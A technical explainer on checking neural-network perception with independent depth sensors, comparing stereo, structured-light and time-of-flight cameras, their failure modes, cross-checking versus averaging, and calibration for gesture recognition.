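# Using independent depth sensors to check learned perception

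## What it means to check one sensor with another

A depth camera's pixels record distance instead of colour, and the resulting image is called a depth map. Some machines carry a depth sensor because it measures things that a colour camera measures badly. A depth sensor can also help catch mistakes. If a neural network working on a colour image reports a clear path, and a depth sensor reports an object half a metre ahead, at least one of them is wrong, and the machine can slow down without first working out which.

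A robot arm moves parts across a workbench while a person works beside it. The arm must stop when a hand enters its path. A colour camera hangs above the bench, and a neural network searches each picture for hands. If the engineers add a depth sensor, how much safety they gain depends on how they use its readings. Averaging the two sensors' readings, the most obvious approach, can hide the error they worry about.

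### Errors without a warning

In learned perception, a trained neural network identifies what is in the scene and where, rather than hand-written rules. To train a network to find hands, for example, people mark the hands in many thousands of pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output matches the marks. The trained network usually works well on pictures that resemble the training pictures, but training does not produce a list of the conditions under which it stops working.

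A detector is a network that finds objects. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of aircraft landing by camera, describes what a detector usually produces: a box around each object, a label for it, and a confidence score. Engineers pick a threshold, and the system drops every detection that scores below it. The detector can then make two kinds of error. A miss is a real object it fails to report, and a ghost is a reported object that isn't there. A higher threshold removes ghosts but adds misses. Designers often choose the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances the share of reports that are real against the share of real objects that are reported. This is an odd choice for the robot arm, because F1 gives a ghost and a miss the same weight, and a needless stop caused by a ghost is much less harmful than a finger crushed because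 of a miss.

A missed object may not produce even a low confidence score to warn of trouble. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for detectors that use laser-scanner data, points out that a missed object may leave no candidate detection at all. The detector then returns the same empty list for a bench with an overlooked hand as for an empty bench.

Scores also mislead when they are poorly calibrated. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of its detections with a score of 0.9 are real. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reviews earlier work on this problem. In 2017 Guo and colleagues showed that modern networks are often overconfident, and that a simple correction after training fixes the scores on data like the training data. Two years later Ovadia and colleagues found that this correction was not enough when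 the data changed, and that ensembles, which pool the outputs of several separately trained networks, did better. But a severe enough change can still make ensembles fail confidently, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-like account of deep learning theory.

*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) reports an experiment on a network that predicts safety from camera images. The researchers measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The network's score fell from 0.944 on normal images to 0.676 on dark ones and 0.774 on blurred ones. The researchers also tested whether the network's own confidence could separate the degraded images from the normal ones. The best confidence measure reached 0.543, barely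 better than guessing, while a separate score for unusual input reached 0.830.

For a machine near people, it also matters whether a detector misses real objects or reports ones that aren't there. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws on two earlier studies of detectors and concludes that unfamiliar conditions cause mainly misses, and that recalibration can correct the confidence scores while accuracy still falls. The first conclusion rests on one detector, trained on one set of road images and tested on another, so the balance of errors may differ elsewhere. The second comes from tests in artificial fog, in which the scores improved but the bounding boxes were still badly placed.

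*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, 2026) uses a second network to monitor detectors that "fail silently", for instance by missing a pedestrian. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision network and rejects any image on which the two diverge. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people on its own and 84.5% in the images that the monitor accepted, with the monitor set to raise false alarms 5% of the time. The detector still missed roughly 15% of the people in those images. Both networks also work from the same photograph, whereas a second sensor adds evidence that the photograph lacks. If a hand lies in deep shadow, for example, the photograph may not contain enough of it for any network to find.

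### How depth cameras came to gesture recognition

Depth cameras first proved useful to the general public in gesture recognition, in which computers interpret hand and body movements. In *Survey on Hand Gesture Recognition from Visual Input*, Linardakis, Varlamis and Papadopoulos (2025) trace the field back to two gloves with built-in sensors, the Sayre Glove of 1977 and the Digital Entry Data Glove of 1983, and date the first camera systems to the early 1980s.

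A camera system has to find a hand before it can interpret it, and early systems often did this by looking for skin colour. Coleca, Martinetz and Barth (2013), in *Gesture Interfaces with Depth Sensors*, attribute this to weak computers and the lack of depth sensors. Kang, Tan and colleagues (2016), in *Hand Segmentation for Hand-Object Interaction from Depth map*, explain that colour is unreliable because objects can be skin-coloured, pigment differs between people, and lighting changes. A colour-based system above the robot's workbench might mistake a cardboard box for a hand or miss a hand in a blue glove.

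Distance makes the job easier, because people who gesture at a machine usually hold their hands out in front of them. The recipe in *Hand Gesture Recognition for Contactless Device Control in Operating Rooms* (2016) takes a few lines. Find the smallest depth in the depth map, m. Keep every pixel whose depth is at most

T = m + α,

where α is a small allowance for the variation in depth across a hand. Of the pixels that remain, keep the largest connected patch that includes the nearest point. That patch is the hand, and colour has played no part in finding it.

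Engineers had three ways of getting such a depth map. Stereo measures distance from the shift of a point between two camera images, structured light from the shift of a projected pattern, and time-of-flight from the travel time of emitted light. According to Coleca and colleagues, the first compact cameras to deliver depth maps at video rate used time-of-flight sensors. Breuer, Eckes and Müller (2007) published a pilot study with one in *Hand Gesture Recognition with a Novel IR Time-of-Flight Range Camera*. In *Gesture recognition with a Time-Of-Flight camera*, Kollorz, Penne and colleagues (2008) tried to recognise 12 static hand gestures with a camera of only 160 by 120 pixels. They said the sensor's big advantage was that it made the hand easier to separate from its background.

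In November 2010, Microsoft released the Kinect, a structured-light camera for its Xbox games console. It delivered 640 by 480 pixels 30 times a second, with a depth resolution of a few centimetres, at a price households would pay. Roboticists adopted it immediately. *Finding people in depth* (Rehg, 2013) found that 9% of the more than 1,600 papers at the two main robotics conferences of 2012 mentioned the Kinect.

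The Kinect still relied on learning. *Real-Time Human Pose Recognition in Parts from Single Depth Images* (Shotton, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, 2011) describes its core software, which assigns each pixel of the depth map to one of 31 body parts. The software uses a decision forest, an older kind of trained program than today's neural networks, and was trained largely on computer-generated depth maps of people in many shapes and poses. The distances were measurements, but identifying a patch of them as a left elbow was a learned judgement and could be wrong in the same way as other learned judgements.

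Distance is not always a reliable guide either. *Articulated Hand Pose Estimation Review* (2016) notes that the hand is not always the nearest object, for example when part of a desk is in view. Kang and colleagues found that the difficult case is a hand holding something, since hand and object are at nearly the same depth. *Enhanced Self-Perception in Mixed Reality* (2020) compared depth, colour and a neural network as ways to pick out a user's arms in six kinds of scene. Depth gave the most consistent results, with a slight drop outdoors, where sunlight may have overwhelmed the sensor's infrared pattern. The comparison probably favours depth, since the test images contained few scenes that are hard for a depth camera, as the paper acknowledges.

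Colour images have meanwhile come back into use, helped by better neural networks and the colour cameras in phones. Of the articles since 2018 that Linardakis and colleagues surveyed, 53% use video, 28% use single colour images and 19% use single images with both colour and depth. Many systems that once needed a depth camera to find a hand can now do it with learned perception alone, so the depth camera can be used to check the result instead.

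### Channels, redundancy and complementarity

A channel is a sensor together with the processing that turns its signal into a statement about the scene. The colour camera above the workbench and its hand-finding network form one channel, which produces statements such as "no hand in the path". A depth sensor and a rule for detecting objects that stick up from the bench form another. The definition includes the processing because errors arise there as well as in the sensor. Two channels that share a camera or a network therefore share all of its faults.

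Two sensors can be complementary or redundant. They are complementary when each supplies something the other lacks. In an example from Coleca and colleagues, a program finds a hand by looking for the nearest skin-coloured object. The depth camera rules out the face, which is further back, and the colour camera rules out the keyboard in front. The rule needs both cameras. Sensors are redundant when more than one of them can do the same task alone. The workbench has redundancy if the arm still stops for a hand when the engineers unplug either the colour camera or the depth sensor.

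Redundant and complementary sensors are easy to confuse because the hardware may look identical. Fusion, which merges data from several sensors into one estimate, tends to make them complementary. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), a blog post by a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, makes this point about cars that combine cameras, radar and laser scanners into a single model of the surroundings. If that model is wrong, the car has no other to check it against, even though it carries three kinds of sensor. Mobileye had a product to promote when it argued for separate channels, each with its own model, but the distinction holds regardless. The post's comparison of two channels to an iPhone and an Android phone, which are very unlikely to crash at the same moment, is weaker because it assumes that the two have no common cause of failure.

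### Averaging and comparing

Suppose the engineers hang two different kinds of depth camera, A and B, above the workbench, and both measure the distance down to the strip of bench in front of the arm. The bare bench is 1.20 m from the cameras, and a hand in the path is about 0.90 m from them. The arm must stop for anything less than 1.00 m from the cameras.

Normally, each camera's reading is off by a small random amount. If these errors are independent and each has a standard deviation σ of 2 cm, the error in the average of the two readings has a standard deviation of σ/√2, or about 1.4 cm. Averaging like this is the simplest form of fusion.

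A cross-check keeps the two estimates separate and compares them. The difference between the readings has a standard deviation of σ√2, about 2.8 cm, so it is noisier than either camera's reading, but it can serve as an alarm. In normal operation the readings will seldom differ by more than 10 cm, so the engineers can have the arm stop whenever they do.

In another case, camera A misses the hand, perhaps because the glove is smooth and featureless and the software has filled in the gap from the bench around it. The table lists this case alongside the others.

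| Situation | A | B | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in path, both right | 0.91 m | 0.89 m | 0.90 m: stop | 0.02 m: no alarm |
| Hand in path, A misses it | 1.20 m | 0.90 m | 1.05 m: keep moving | 0.30 m: alarm |
| Empty bench, B reports a ghost | 1.20 m | 0.90 m | 1.05 m: keep moving | 0.30 m: alarm |
| Hand in path, both miss it | 1.20 m | 1.20 m | 1.20 m: keep moving | 0.00 m: no alarm |

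When A misses the hand, the average is 1.05 m, a height where there is neither a hand nor a bench, and the arm keeps moving. Camera B's reading was correct, but averaging it with A's gave a wrong result. Comparing the two readings catches the error easily, because they differ by more than ten times the normal scatter. A machine can compare the readings first and then average them if they agree, but if it averages first and discards the originals, it can no longer make the comparison.

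A disagreement between A and B reveals an error but not which of them made it. In the next row of the table, the readings are the same whether A has missed a hand or B has falsely detected one. This is acceptable for the robot arm, because stopping is safe in both cases and a false detection delays work by only a few seconds. A car at speed on a motorway has no equally harmless response.

A cross-check also works when the two channels' outputs can't be averaged. If the colour channel outputs "no hand" and the depth channel detects an object 30 cm above the bench, the two results plainly conflict. Cross-checks usually take this form when one of the channels is learned perception.

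The last row is the troublesome one. Write d for the true distance, c for any error that the two cameras share, and e₁ and e₂ for the errors peculiar to each. The readings are

r₁ = d + c + e₁ and r₂ = d + c + e₂,

and their difference is

r₁ − r₂ = e₁ − e₂.

The true distance cancels out of the difference, so the machine can detect that two answers conflict without knowing the right one. But the shared error c cancels too, even though it remains in full in the average. Two cameras that both miss the hand will agree perfectly, and channels fail on the same scene more often than they would by chance. Agreement is therefore good evidence only if the channels would probably have disagreed had one of them been wrong.

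## How stereo, structured-light and time-of-flight cameras measure distance

Whether two depth cameras would disagree when one is wrong depends partly on how each measures distance. Stereo and structured-light cameras both triangulate, computing the distance to a point from its directions as seen from two devices a known distance apart. Time-of-flight cameras measure how long light takes to travel to the point and back. Many conditions cause errors in only one of these methods, but some surfaces, especially mirrors and clear glass, cause errors in both.

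### Stereo

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. The gap between them is the baseline, B. A nearby point lands at clearly different positions in the two images, and a distant point at almost the same position. The shift in pixels is the disparity, d. If f is the focal length, also expressed in pixels, similar triangles give the depth Z:

Z = fB/d.

For a stereo camera with focal length f = 800 pixels and baseline B = 0.12 m, fB is 96, so the disparity in pixels is 96 divided by the distance in metres. If the camera hangs above the workbench, the bare bench at 1.20 m has a disparity of 80 pixels and a hand at 0.90 m has a disparity of about 107 pixels.

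The hard part is matching each pixel in one image to the pixel in the other that shows the same point. Because the lenses sit side by side, software can line the images up so that the match must lie in the same row. It then compares a small patch around the pixel with patches along that row of the other image and picks the most similar one. Doing this for every pixel produces the depth map.

Even a correct match is usually off by a fraction of a pixel. Differentiating the depth formula gives the effect on distance:

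dZ/dd = −fB/d² = −Z²/(fB), so σ_Z = Z²σ_d/(fB).

Here σ_d is the standard deviation of the disparity error and σ_Z that of the depth error. With σ_d = 0.25 pixel, the example camera has a depth error of about 2.6 mm at 1 m, 65 mm at 5 m and 260 mm at 10 m, so the error grows with the square of the distance. At 4 m the formula gives 42 mm, which is of the same order as manufacturers' figures. According to *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications* (2025), the makers of three current models state an error below 2% at that distance, or 80 mm. A longer baseline reduces the error but makes the two views less alike and so harder to match.

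The formula covers only small errors around the right match, but a wrong match can produce almost any distance. Suppose the bench has rows of identical holes, 20 pixels apart in the image. If the software matches a hole to its neighbour, it may find a disparity of 100 pixels instead of 80 and place the bench at 0.96 m. The arm then stops for an obstacle that isn't there. Blank surfaces, such as the smooth glove that camera A missed, are also hard to match, because every patch looks like the one next to it. The software then leaves a gap in the depth map or fills it in. *MAROON* (Wirth, Bräunig and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of optical depth cameras with radar, adds poor lighting and blur to the causes of ambiguous matches. Shiny surfaces can also cause wrong matches, because their highlights move when the viewpoint changes.

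Some points have no match. Beside the hand, a strip of bench about 4 cm wide is visible from one lens and hidden from the other. Triangulation requires views from two directions, so the depth there has to be left blank or guessed.

### Structured light

Structured light uses the same triangulation as stereo but replaces one camera with a projector. The projector casts a known pattern onto the scene, and the camera photographs it from the side. Because the position of each part of the pattern in the projector is known, software can treat the pattern as a second camera's image and apply the same formula, Z = fB/d.

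Some systems project a sequence of striped patterns, so that each column of the scene receives its own sequence of light and dark. Ten patterns are enough to distinguish 1,024 columns, but the scene has to stay still while they are projected. The first Kinect instead projected one fixed pattern of infrared dots, so it could measure moving people. *Kinect Range Sensing* (Sarbolandi, Lefloch and Kolb, 2015) reports that the projector and camera sat 7.5 cm apart, and that the software matched patches of typically 9 by 9 pixels to a stored copy of the pattern, to the nearest eighth of a pixel. At the focal length measured in the paper, about 583 pixels, an eighth of a pixel corresponds to 3 mm of depth at 1 m and 26 mm at 3 m, so a smooth wall across the room appeared as a series of steps.

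The projected dots add texture to a blank wall, and they work in the dark. But the camera depends on detecting its own projected pattern when the light returns. Sunlight can wash out the dots, a black surface can absorb them, and a shiny one can reflect them away from the camera. Occlusion is still a problem, because the hand can block the projector's light from a strip of bench that is in the camera's view.

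Many current products combine stereo and structured light in a design called active stereo. A projector adds infrared dots to the scene, and two cameras match both the dots and the scene's natural texture. If the dots fade in bright light, the natural texture may still be enough for matching. Product descriptions and papers often call these cameras structured-light cameras, so it is easy to buy two sensors with different labels that triangulate in nearly the same way.

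### Time-of-flight

*An Overview of Depth Cameras and Range Scanners Based on Time-of-Flight Technologies* (Horaud, Hansard and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways of timing light. Direct time-of-flight sensors emit a pulse lasting a few nanoseconds and time its return. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, and the pulse has to travel out and back, so a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 cm. Detectors that respond to single photons can time an arrival to within tens of picoseconds, which corresponds to several millimetres. The short pulse is much brighter than the surrounding light, so these laser scanners can work outdoors and over long distances.

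Most indoor time-of-flight cameras use the indirect method. They emit light whose brightness rises and falls f times a second, where f now stands for the modulation frequency. The returning light follows the same rhythm with a delay, and the camera measures this delay as a phase shift φ, a fraction of a full cycle. Each pixel compares the returning light with a copy of the outgoing signal, and repeats the comparison with the copy shifted by a quarter, a half and three quarters of a cycle. The four results are

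C₀ = K cos φ + D, C₁ = −K sin φ + D, C₂ = −K cos φ + D, C₃ = K sin φ + D.

K depends on how much of the camera's own light returns, and D on the steady background light. Subtracting the results in pairs removes D, and dividing one difference by the other removes K:

tan φ = (C₃ − C₁)/(C₀ − C₂).

The signs of the two differences settle which quarter of the cycle φ lies in. The distance then follows from the speed of light, c:

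distance = cφ/(4πf).

After a full cycle the phase starts again from zero, so readings repeat beyond a distance of c/(2f). At 30 MHz this is 5 m, and each metre adds 72 degrees of phase. The bench at 1.20 m produces a shift of 86.4 degrees, and the hand at 0.90 m produces a shift of 64.8 degrees. A bright object 5.90 m away also produces a shift of 64.8 degrees, so the camera would place it at 0.90 m, the same distance as the hand.

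Measuring at a second frequency resolves this. At 31 MHz, readings repeat every 4.84 m, so the object at 5.90 m appears at 1.06 m. The 30 MHz reading could mean 0.90 m, 5.90 m and so on, while the 31 MHz reading could mean 1.06 m or 5.90 m, so only 5.90 m fits both. A designer could instead lower the frequency, but at 15 MHz a one-degree phase error shifts the measured distance by 28 mm, compared with 14 mm at 30 MHz.

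A time-of-flight camera with its lamp right next to the lens has almost no baseline, so it avoids both the large shadows and the error growth of triangulation. Its readings still become noisier with distance because less of its light returns.

### When the light misbehaves

The phase formula assumes that light travels straight to one surface and straight back. In a corner, some light bounces from one wall to the other before returning, which is called multipath. The pixel adds the direct and indirect light together, and the sum is a wave of the same frequency with a phase between the two. Suppose light from the bench at 1.20 m mixes with indirect light that is 30% as strong and whose path length corresponds to a distance of 1.60 m. At 30 MHz the camera reads 1.29 m, and the four samples don't show that two paths contributed.

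Mixed pixels arise in the same way at edges. If a pixel receives equal amounts of light from the hand at 0.90 m and the bench at 1.20 m, it reads 1.05 m. The camera in effect averages the two distances within the pixel, before any software can compare them. Skin adds a smaller error because infrared light scatters beneath its surface before re-emerging. Wirth and colleagues measured an open hand as about 5 mm farther away than it was, and think this scattering is a plausible cause.

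Multipath affects triangulation much less than it affects time-of-flight measurement. Stray light lowers the contrast of a projected pattern but rarely shifts its dots, although a very shiny surface can reflect dots onto another object.

Sunlight interferes with structured-light and time-of-flight cameras because it contains plenty of the infrared they emit. Filters block most other wavelengths but have to let this infrared through. In structured light, sunlight reduces the contrast between the dots and the background until matching fails. Time-of-flight cameras subtract the steady part of the sunlight but not its random fluctuations, and very strong light saturates their pixels so that they can record nothing more. Stereo cameras without a projector usually benefit from daylight, but not from every strong light. When *Event Spectroscopy* (2025) added a bright external light to a dim scene,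 the error of an Intel RealSense camera rose by 56% with its projector off and 44% with it on.

Dark surfaces return too little light, and shiny ones return either too much or almost none, if they are at an angle. *Towards comparable quality-assured Azure Kinect body tracking results in a study setting* notes that weak or saturated infrared signals can invalidate depth measurements from Microsoft's Azure Kinect, a time-of-flight camera. Whether a surface is too dark depends on how much infrared it reflects, which is hard to judge by eye.

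Two cameras that emit light can also interfere with each other. A structured-light camera may match dots from the other's projector, and a time-of-flight camera may measure part of the other's flickering light as if it were its own. Time-of-flight cameras can avoid this by flickering at different frequencies, and Horaud and colleagues mention a model that allows six to run together this way. Heat causes slower errors, because a camera's parts expand and the delays in its electronics change as it warms up. In the example stereo camera, a warp that shifts one image by one pixel changes the measured distance to an object at 5 m by about 26 cm. The error is the same in every frame, so averaging over time won't reveal it.

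### The two Kinects

The first Kinect used structured light and the second used time of flight, so researchers could compare the two methods in products made for the same purpose. Sarbolandi and colleagues tested both cameras in seven set-ups, each designed to isolate one or two sources of error. They used Microsoft's drivers, whose workings were not public, and the newer camera was a prototype, so some of the differences may come from software rather than physics.

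To test background light, they placed each camera 1.2 m from a white wall and lit the wall with halogen lamps. The structured-light Kinect worked well up to 1 microwatt per square centimetre, about a tenth of their reference level for sunlight, and returned no readings above that. The time-of-flight Kinect kept working at twice the sunlight level, but the standard deviation of its readings rose to as much as 42 mm.

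On a flat wall, the structured-light readings scattered around the true plane by up to 4.8 mm at distances within 1.5 m and up to 30.9 mm within 3.5 m. This is a 6.4-fold rise, compared with the 5.4-fold rise the square law predicts. The time-of-flight readings stayed within 1.65 mm of the plane over the whole range. These figures measure only how flat the wall appeared. Near the centre of the image, the measured distance was off by up to 34 mm with structured light below 3 m, and by up to 29 mm with time-of-flight.

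The tests with milk and with a whiteboard are more useful for anyone who wants one camera to check the other. The researchers filled a clear plastic cylinder with milk and repeatedly diluted it by half, down to 0.2%. Above about 3% milk, the structured-light Kinect was accurate to within 1.5 mm. In thinner mixtures, it marked over 90% of the pixels as invalid. The time-of-flight Kinect overestimated the distance by 12 mm at best and about 400 mm at worst, because light that scattered through the liquid arrived late. It marked almost none of these readings as invalid. A machine can stop when it receives invalid pixels, but it gets no warning of a wrong distance that isn't flagged.

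In the whiteboard test, the researchers turned the board in front of a white screen to provoke multipath. When the board was less than 10 degrees from edge-on, the time-of-flight Kinect produced errors of up to 800 mm and did not mark many of them as invalid. The structured-light sensor marked most of these pixels invalid, and its error was below 5 mm at angles above 20 degrees.

The two cameras' roles reversed when the target was moving. The researchers spun a spoked wheel in front of a wall, so about half the pixels at the rim should have shown spokes and the other half the wall. At 100 turns a minute, the structured-light Kinect reported spokes at nearly 100% of those pixels, as if the wheel were a solid disc. The time-of-flight Kinect instead marked more pixels as invalid. In one part of the wheel, the invalid share rose from 11% at rest to 36% at full speed.

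Pointing a second Kinect of the same kind at the same wall invalidated up to 16% of the structured-light pixels and up to 23% of the time-of-flight pixels. The time-of-flight errors came in bursts that affected about a quarter of the frames, probably because the two cameras' signals drifted in and out of sync. In the warm-up test, the structured-light Kinect fluctuated strongly for ten minutes, and its error then gradually rose to 7.1 mm over two hours. The time-of-flight Kinect's error stayed below 5.3 mm, partly because it has a fan, which its powerful lamp requires.

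Sarbolandi and colleagues reduced these results to failure ratios that a buyer can multiply together. For recognising facial gestures at 1.2 m in an office, the product of the ratios was 11.68 in favour of time-of-flight. They call the rule very coarse, and the product is hard to interpret because it weights a few millimetres of unevenness the same as a loss of all depth. The separate results matter more for a cross-check. The two cameras failed differently in the tests with milk, the whiteboard and the spinning wheel, so comparing their readings could have revealed errors.

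### Depth cameras in 2026

Recent tests show that the camera model can matter as much as the measurement principle. In *Evaluation Protocols and Validation for Cameras in Indoor Healthcare Monitoring*, Dadashzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a flat target 1 to 5 m away and checked four cameras against laser range finders. The Femto Bolt, a time-of-flight camera, had errors of 11 to 18 mm in normal light, which changed little with distance. The other three cameras triangulate, and their errors grew with distance as expected, but by very different amounts. Of the two that use active stereo, the RealSense D456 matched the Femto Bolt's accuracy up to 3 m, but the OAK-D Pro was the least accurate of the four. Errors at 5 m ranged from about 10 mm to more than 1,400 mm across the test.

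The OAK-D Pro's readings at 5 m also scattered by 1.17 m. Errors of a quarter of a pixel are too small to explain this. In the earlier example camera, that much scatter would require a disparity error of four or five pixels, which suggests that the OAK-D Pro was matching the wrong points. Dadashzadeh and colleagues suggest its shorter baseline and low-power processor as causes. They don't rank the principles because they tested only one time-of-flight camera and one passive stereo camera.

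They also combined three of the cameras with a neural network that finds a person's joints in the colour image, and took each joint's depth from the depth map. The network was about equally accurate in the 2D image with all three cameras. In 3D, the average joint error was 104 mm with the Femto Bolt, 134 mm with the RealSense and 345 mm with the ZED2, a passive stereo camera. A different network produced almost the same figures, which suggests that most of the difference between cameras came from the depth measurement.

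At close range the order changes. Henrich, Weiherer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Commercial Depth Sensor Accuracy for Medical Applications*, measured pork tissue and a silicone kidney model from about 50 cm, using points touched with a tracked stylus as the reference. A Zivid structured-light camera had the smallest average errors, 1.2 to 2.2 mm, but took over a second to produce each depth map. A small time-of-flight camera was off by 4.7 to 7.0 mm, and a RealSense D405 stereo camera by 4.5 to 7.1 mm. Moving the RealSense from 50 to 33 cm reduced its error on pork belly from 5.5 to 3.3 mm. If the error depended only on the square of the distance, it would have fallen to about 2.4 mm, so part of it must have other causes. The plain white table around the objects probably provided too little texture for stereo matching. All these error figures exclude holes in the depth map, which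 favours any camera that leaves difficult areas blank.

The ZED 2i, also a stereo camera, triangulates from two lenses but uses a neural network to match points between their images. Its error was 1.6 mm on real tissue, close to that of the structured-light camera, but 6.0 mm on the dark, uniform silicone, the worst of the four cameras. An engineer who wants to check a neural network with a depth sensor therefore needs to know whether the sensor also uses one.

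### Surfaces that defeat every optical method

Wirth and colleagues recorded 45 objects with four sensors at once: a passive stereo camera, an active stereo camera, an infrared time-of-flight camera and an imaging radar, which uses radio waves about 4 mm long. The objects stood 30 to 50 cm from the radar, with the cameras a few centimetres further back. They used five high-quality cameras to get reference shapes, and painted speckles on difficult objects for a separate reference picture. The table gives the average depth error in centimetres for some of the objects at the shortest distance.

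| Object | Passive stereo | Active stereo | Infrared time-of-flight | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Open hand | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Metal plate | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Candle | 2.10 | 0.42 | 2.78 | 7.41 |
| Transparent flowerpot | 3.50 | 2.08 | 5.24 | 2.74 |
| Mirror | 30.82 | 39.66 | 37.84 | 0.93 |

The mirror is the worst case for a cross-check because timing the light and triangulating it give the same wrong answer, the distance to the reflection. Light reflected by a flat mirror travels the same distance, and arrives from the same direction, as if the object stood behind the glass. The average errors of the three cameras were within 9 cm of one another, less than the 10 cm difference that sets off the alarm at the workbench. Individual pixels varied much more, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would have raised some alarms, even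 though neither method had measured the distance to the mirror. The radar did measure it, because its waves passed through the glass and bounced off the silver behind it. But the radar was the worst sensor on the candle, and it needed 78 seconds of computing for each image.

Clear glass lets most light through, and *When Depth Lies* (2026) explains that transparent objects can produce either missing readings or the depth of whatever is behind them. In the second case, the depth map can look reasonable even though the glass is missing from it. Stereo matching suffers because the foreground and background appear mixed in the same patch. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026) reports that an Orbbec camera, which the paper classes as structured light, and a ZED stereo camera both failed on glass walls, windows and gym mirrors. In an aquarium tunnel, the ZED produced almost nothing.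 The paper offers a neural network that fills the gaps with plausible depth. This may help a robot find its way, but it is a problem for checking perception because guesses replace the gaps that showed where the sensor had no reading.

A network that estimates depth from the colour image can fail in the same scenes as a depth sensor, so it is not a safe substitute. *Depth-Guided Video Object Counting in Crowded Scenes* (2026) describes an attempt to count bottles and cans in drinks cabinets with glass doors, where reflections spoiled the sensor's readings and the depth predicted by a network was also poor.

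Changing how a time-of-flight sensor times the light does not help with glass. *Is my Depth Ground-Truth Good Enough?* (2022) trained the same kind of network on depth maps from different sensors and compared its output with accurate scans. On transparent objects, the error was 208 mm after training on either direct or indirect time-of-flight, 87 mm after training on active stereo, and 45 mm after training on the accurate scans. These are errors in the networks' output, not in raw sensor readings. The network trained on direct time-of-flight had an error of only 90 mm when scored against that sensor's own depth maps. It had learned some of the sensor's mistakes, so checking it against the same sensor would understate its error.

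Cameras that work on different principles can also use the same wavelength. Both Kinects used laser light at 850 nanometres, just beyond what people can see. Of the cameras that Wirth and colleagues tested, the active stereo model emits at 840 to 860 nanometres and the time-of-flight model at 860. A surface that absorbs this light weakens the signal for both, and sunlight at these wavelengths interferes with both. The cameras can also interfere with each other, which is why the 2022 study had to trigger its three infrared sensors at different moments. A stereo camera that works with visible light shares fewer of these weaknesses with a structured-light camera, but both rely on triangulation, so both have blind strips and an error that grows with distance.

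The last table compares how the principles perform under each condition. In the table, "stereo" means stereo without a projector. Active stereo, which adds a projector, behaves more like structured light in the dark and more like ordinary stereo in the sun.

| Condition | Stereo | Structured light | Time-of-flight | Principles in trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank surface, good light | Nothing to match | Works | Works | One |
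| Repetitive texture | May match the wrong repeat | Works | Works | One |
| Darkness | Nothing to match | Works | Works | One |
| Corner or bright object nearby | Mostly works | Mostly works | Reads too far | One |
| Point hidden from one side | Blank or guess | Blank or guess | Mostly works | Two |
| Large distance | Error grows with the square | Error grows with the square; pattern fades | Noisier; readings may repeat | Two, and sometimes three |
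| Direct sunlight | Usually works; glare can hurt | Pattern disappears | Noisier; may saturate | Two |
| Another infrared camera | Works | Confuses the patterns | Errors, often in bursts | Two |
| Dark, uniform surface | Little to match | Weak pattern | Weak signal | Three |
| Polished metal | Highlights mislead matching | Dots glare or vanish | May saturate | Up to three, depending on angle |
| Fast motion | Blur | Gaps may fill in | Invalid or wrong edges | Three |
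| Warming up | Slow drift | Slow drift | Slow drift | Three |
| Clear glass | Background or blank | Background or blank | Background, too far or blank | Three |
| Mirror | Distance to the reflection | Distance to the reflection | Distance to the reflection | Three, in agreement |

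## How depth readings are combined and compared in gesture recognition

The workbench calculations assumed that cameras A and B measure the same spot. Real cameras sit in different places, point in slightly different directions and often have different numbers of pixels, so the same pixel position in two depth maps usually shows different things. Engineers have to match readings of the same spot before they can merge or compare them. This is difficult in gesture recognition because a finger is only about 1.5 cm wide, so a small misalignment pairs a reading of the finger with one of whatever is behind it.

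### Bringing two cameras into one view

The first step is to calibrate the cameras by estimating each one's focal length, image centre and lens distortion, along with the rotation R and shift t that convert positions measured from one camera into positions measured from another. Engineers usually photograph a printed pattern from many angles and solve for the values that best fit the corner positions in the images. A time-of-flight camera records the pattern in infrared, so Meuleman, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *FloatingFusion*, used a checkerboard that absorbs infrared much as it absorbs visible light.

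In *Hand Gesture Recognition with Jointly Calibrated Leap Motion and Depth Sensor* (2016), Marin, Dominio and Zanuttigh used the user's open hand to calibrate the first Kinect with a Leap Motion, a small desktop sensor with two infrared cameras that reports the positions of the palm and fingertips. In the Kinect's depth map, they took the fingertips to be the points on the hand's outline farthest from the palm. They then computed the rotation and translation that brought the two sets of fingertips closest together. The remaining error averaged about 9 mm, although an earlier study had put the Leap Motion's own error at 0.2 mm. The Kinect's coarser readings probably explain much of the gap, and the two devices may also place the fingertip at different points on the finger.

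A calibration can also go out of date. In *DuoDepth*, Chugunov and Zakhor (2019) found that disturbances as small as a moving camera cable could misalign their two depth cameras by millimetres. They corrected this at the start of each session with iterative closest point, which repeatedly pairs each point in one camera's data with the nearest point in the other's and adjusts the alignment to bring the paired points closer together.

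This problem is harder on phones, because many steady the picture by moving the main lens with magnets, so the lens position changes from shot to shot. Meuleman and colleagues recalibrated for every photograph, with an average rotation error of 1.26 degrees. That error can shift a point 0.9 m away by 20 mm sideways, more than the width of a finger. When they used one fixed calibration, the average error of the merged depth map rose from 24 mm to 73 mm. Properly calibrated stereo without the time-of-flight sensor had an error of 35 mm, so merging with a stale calibration was worse than not merging.

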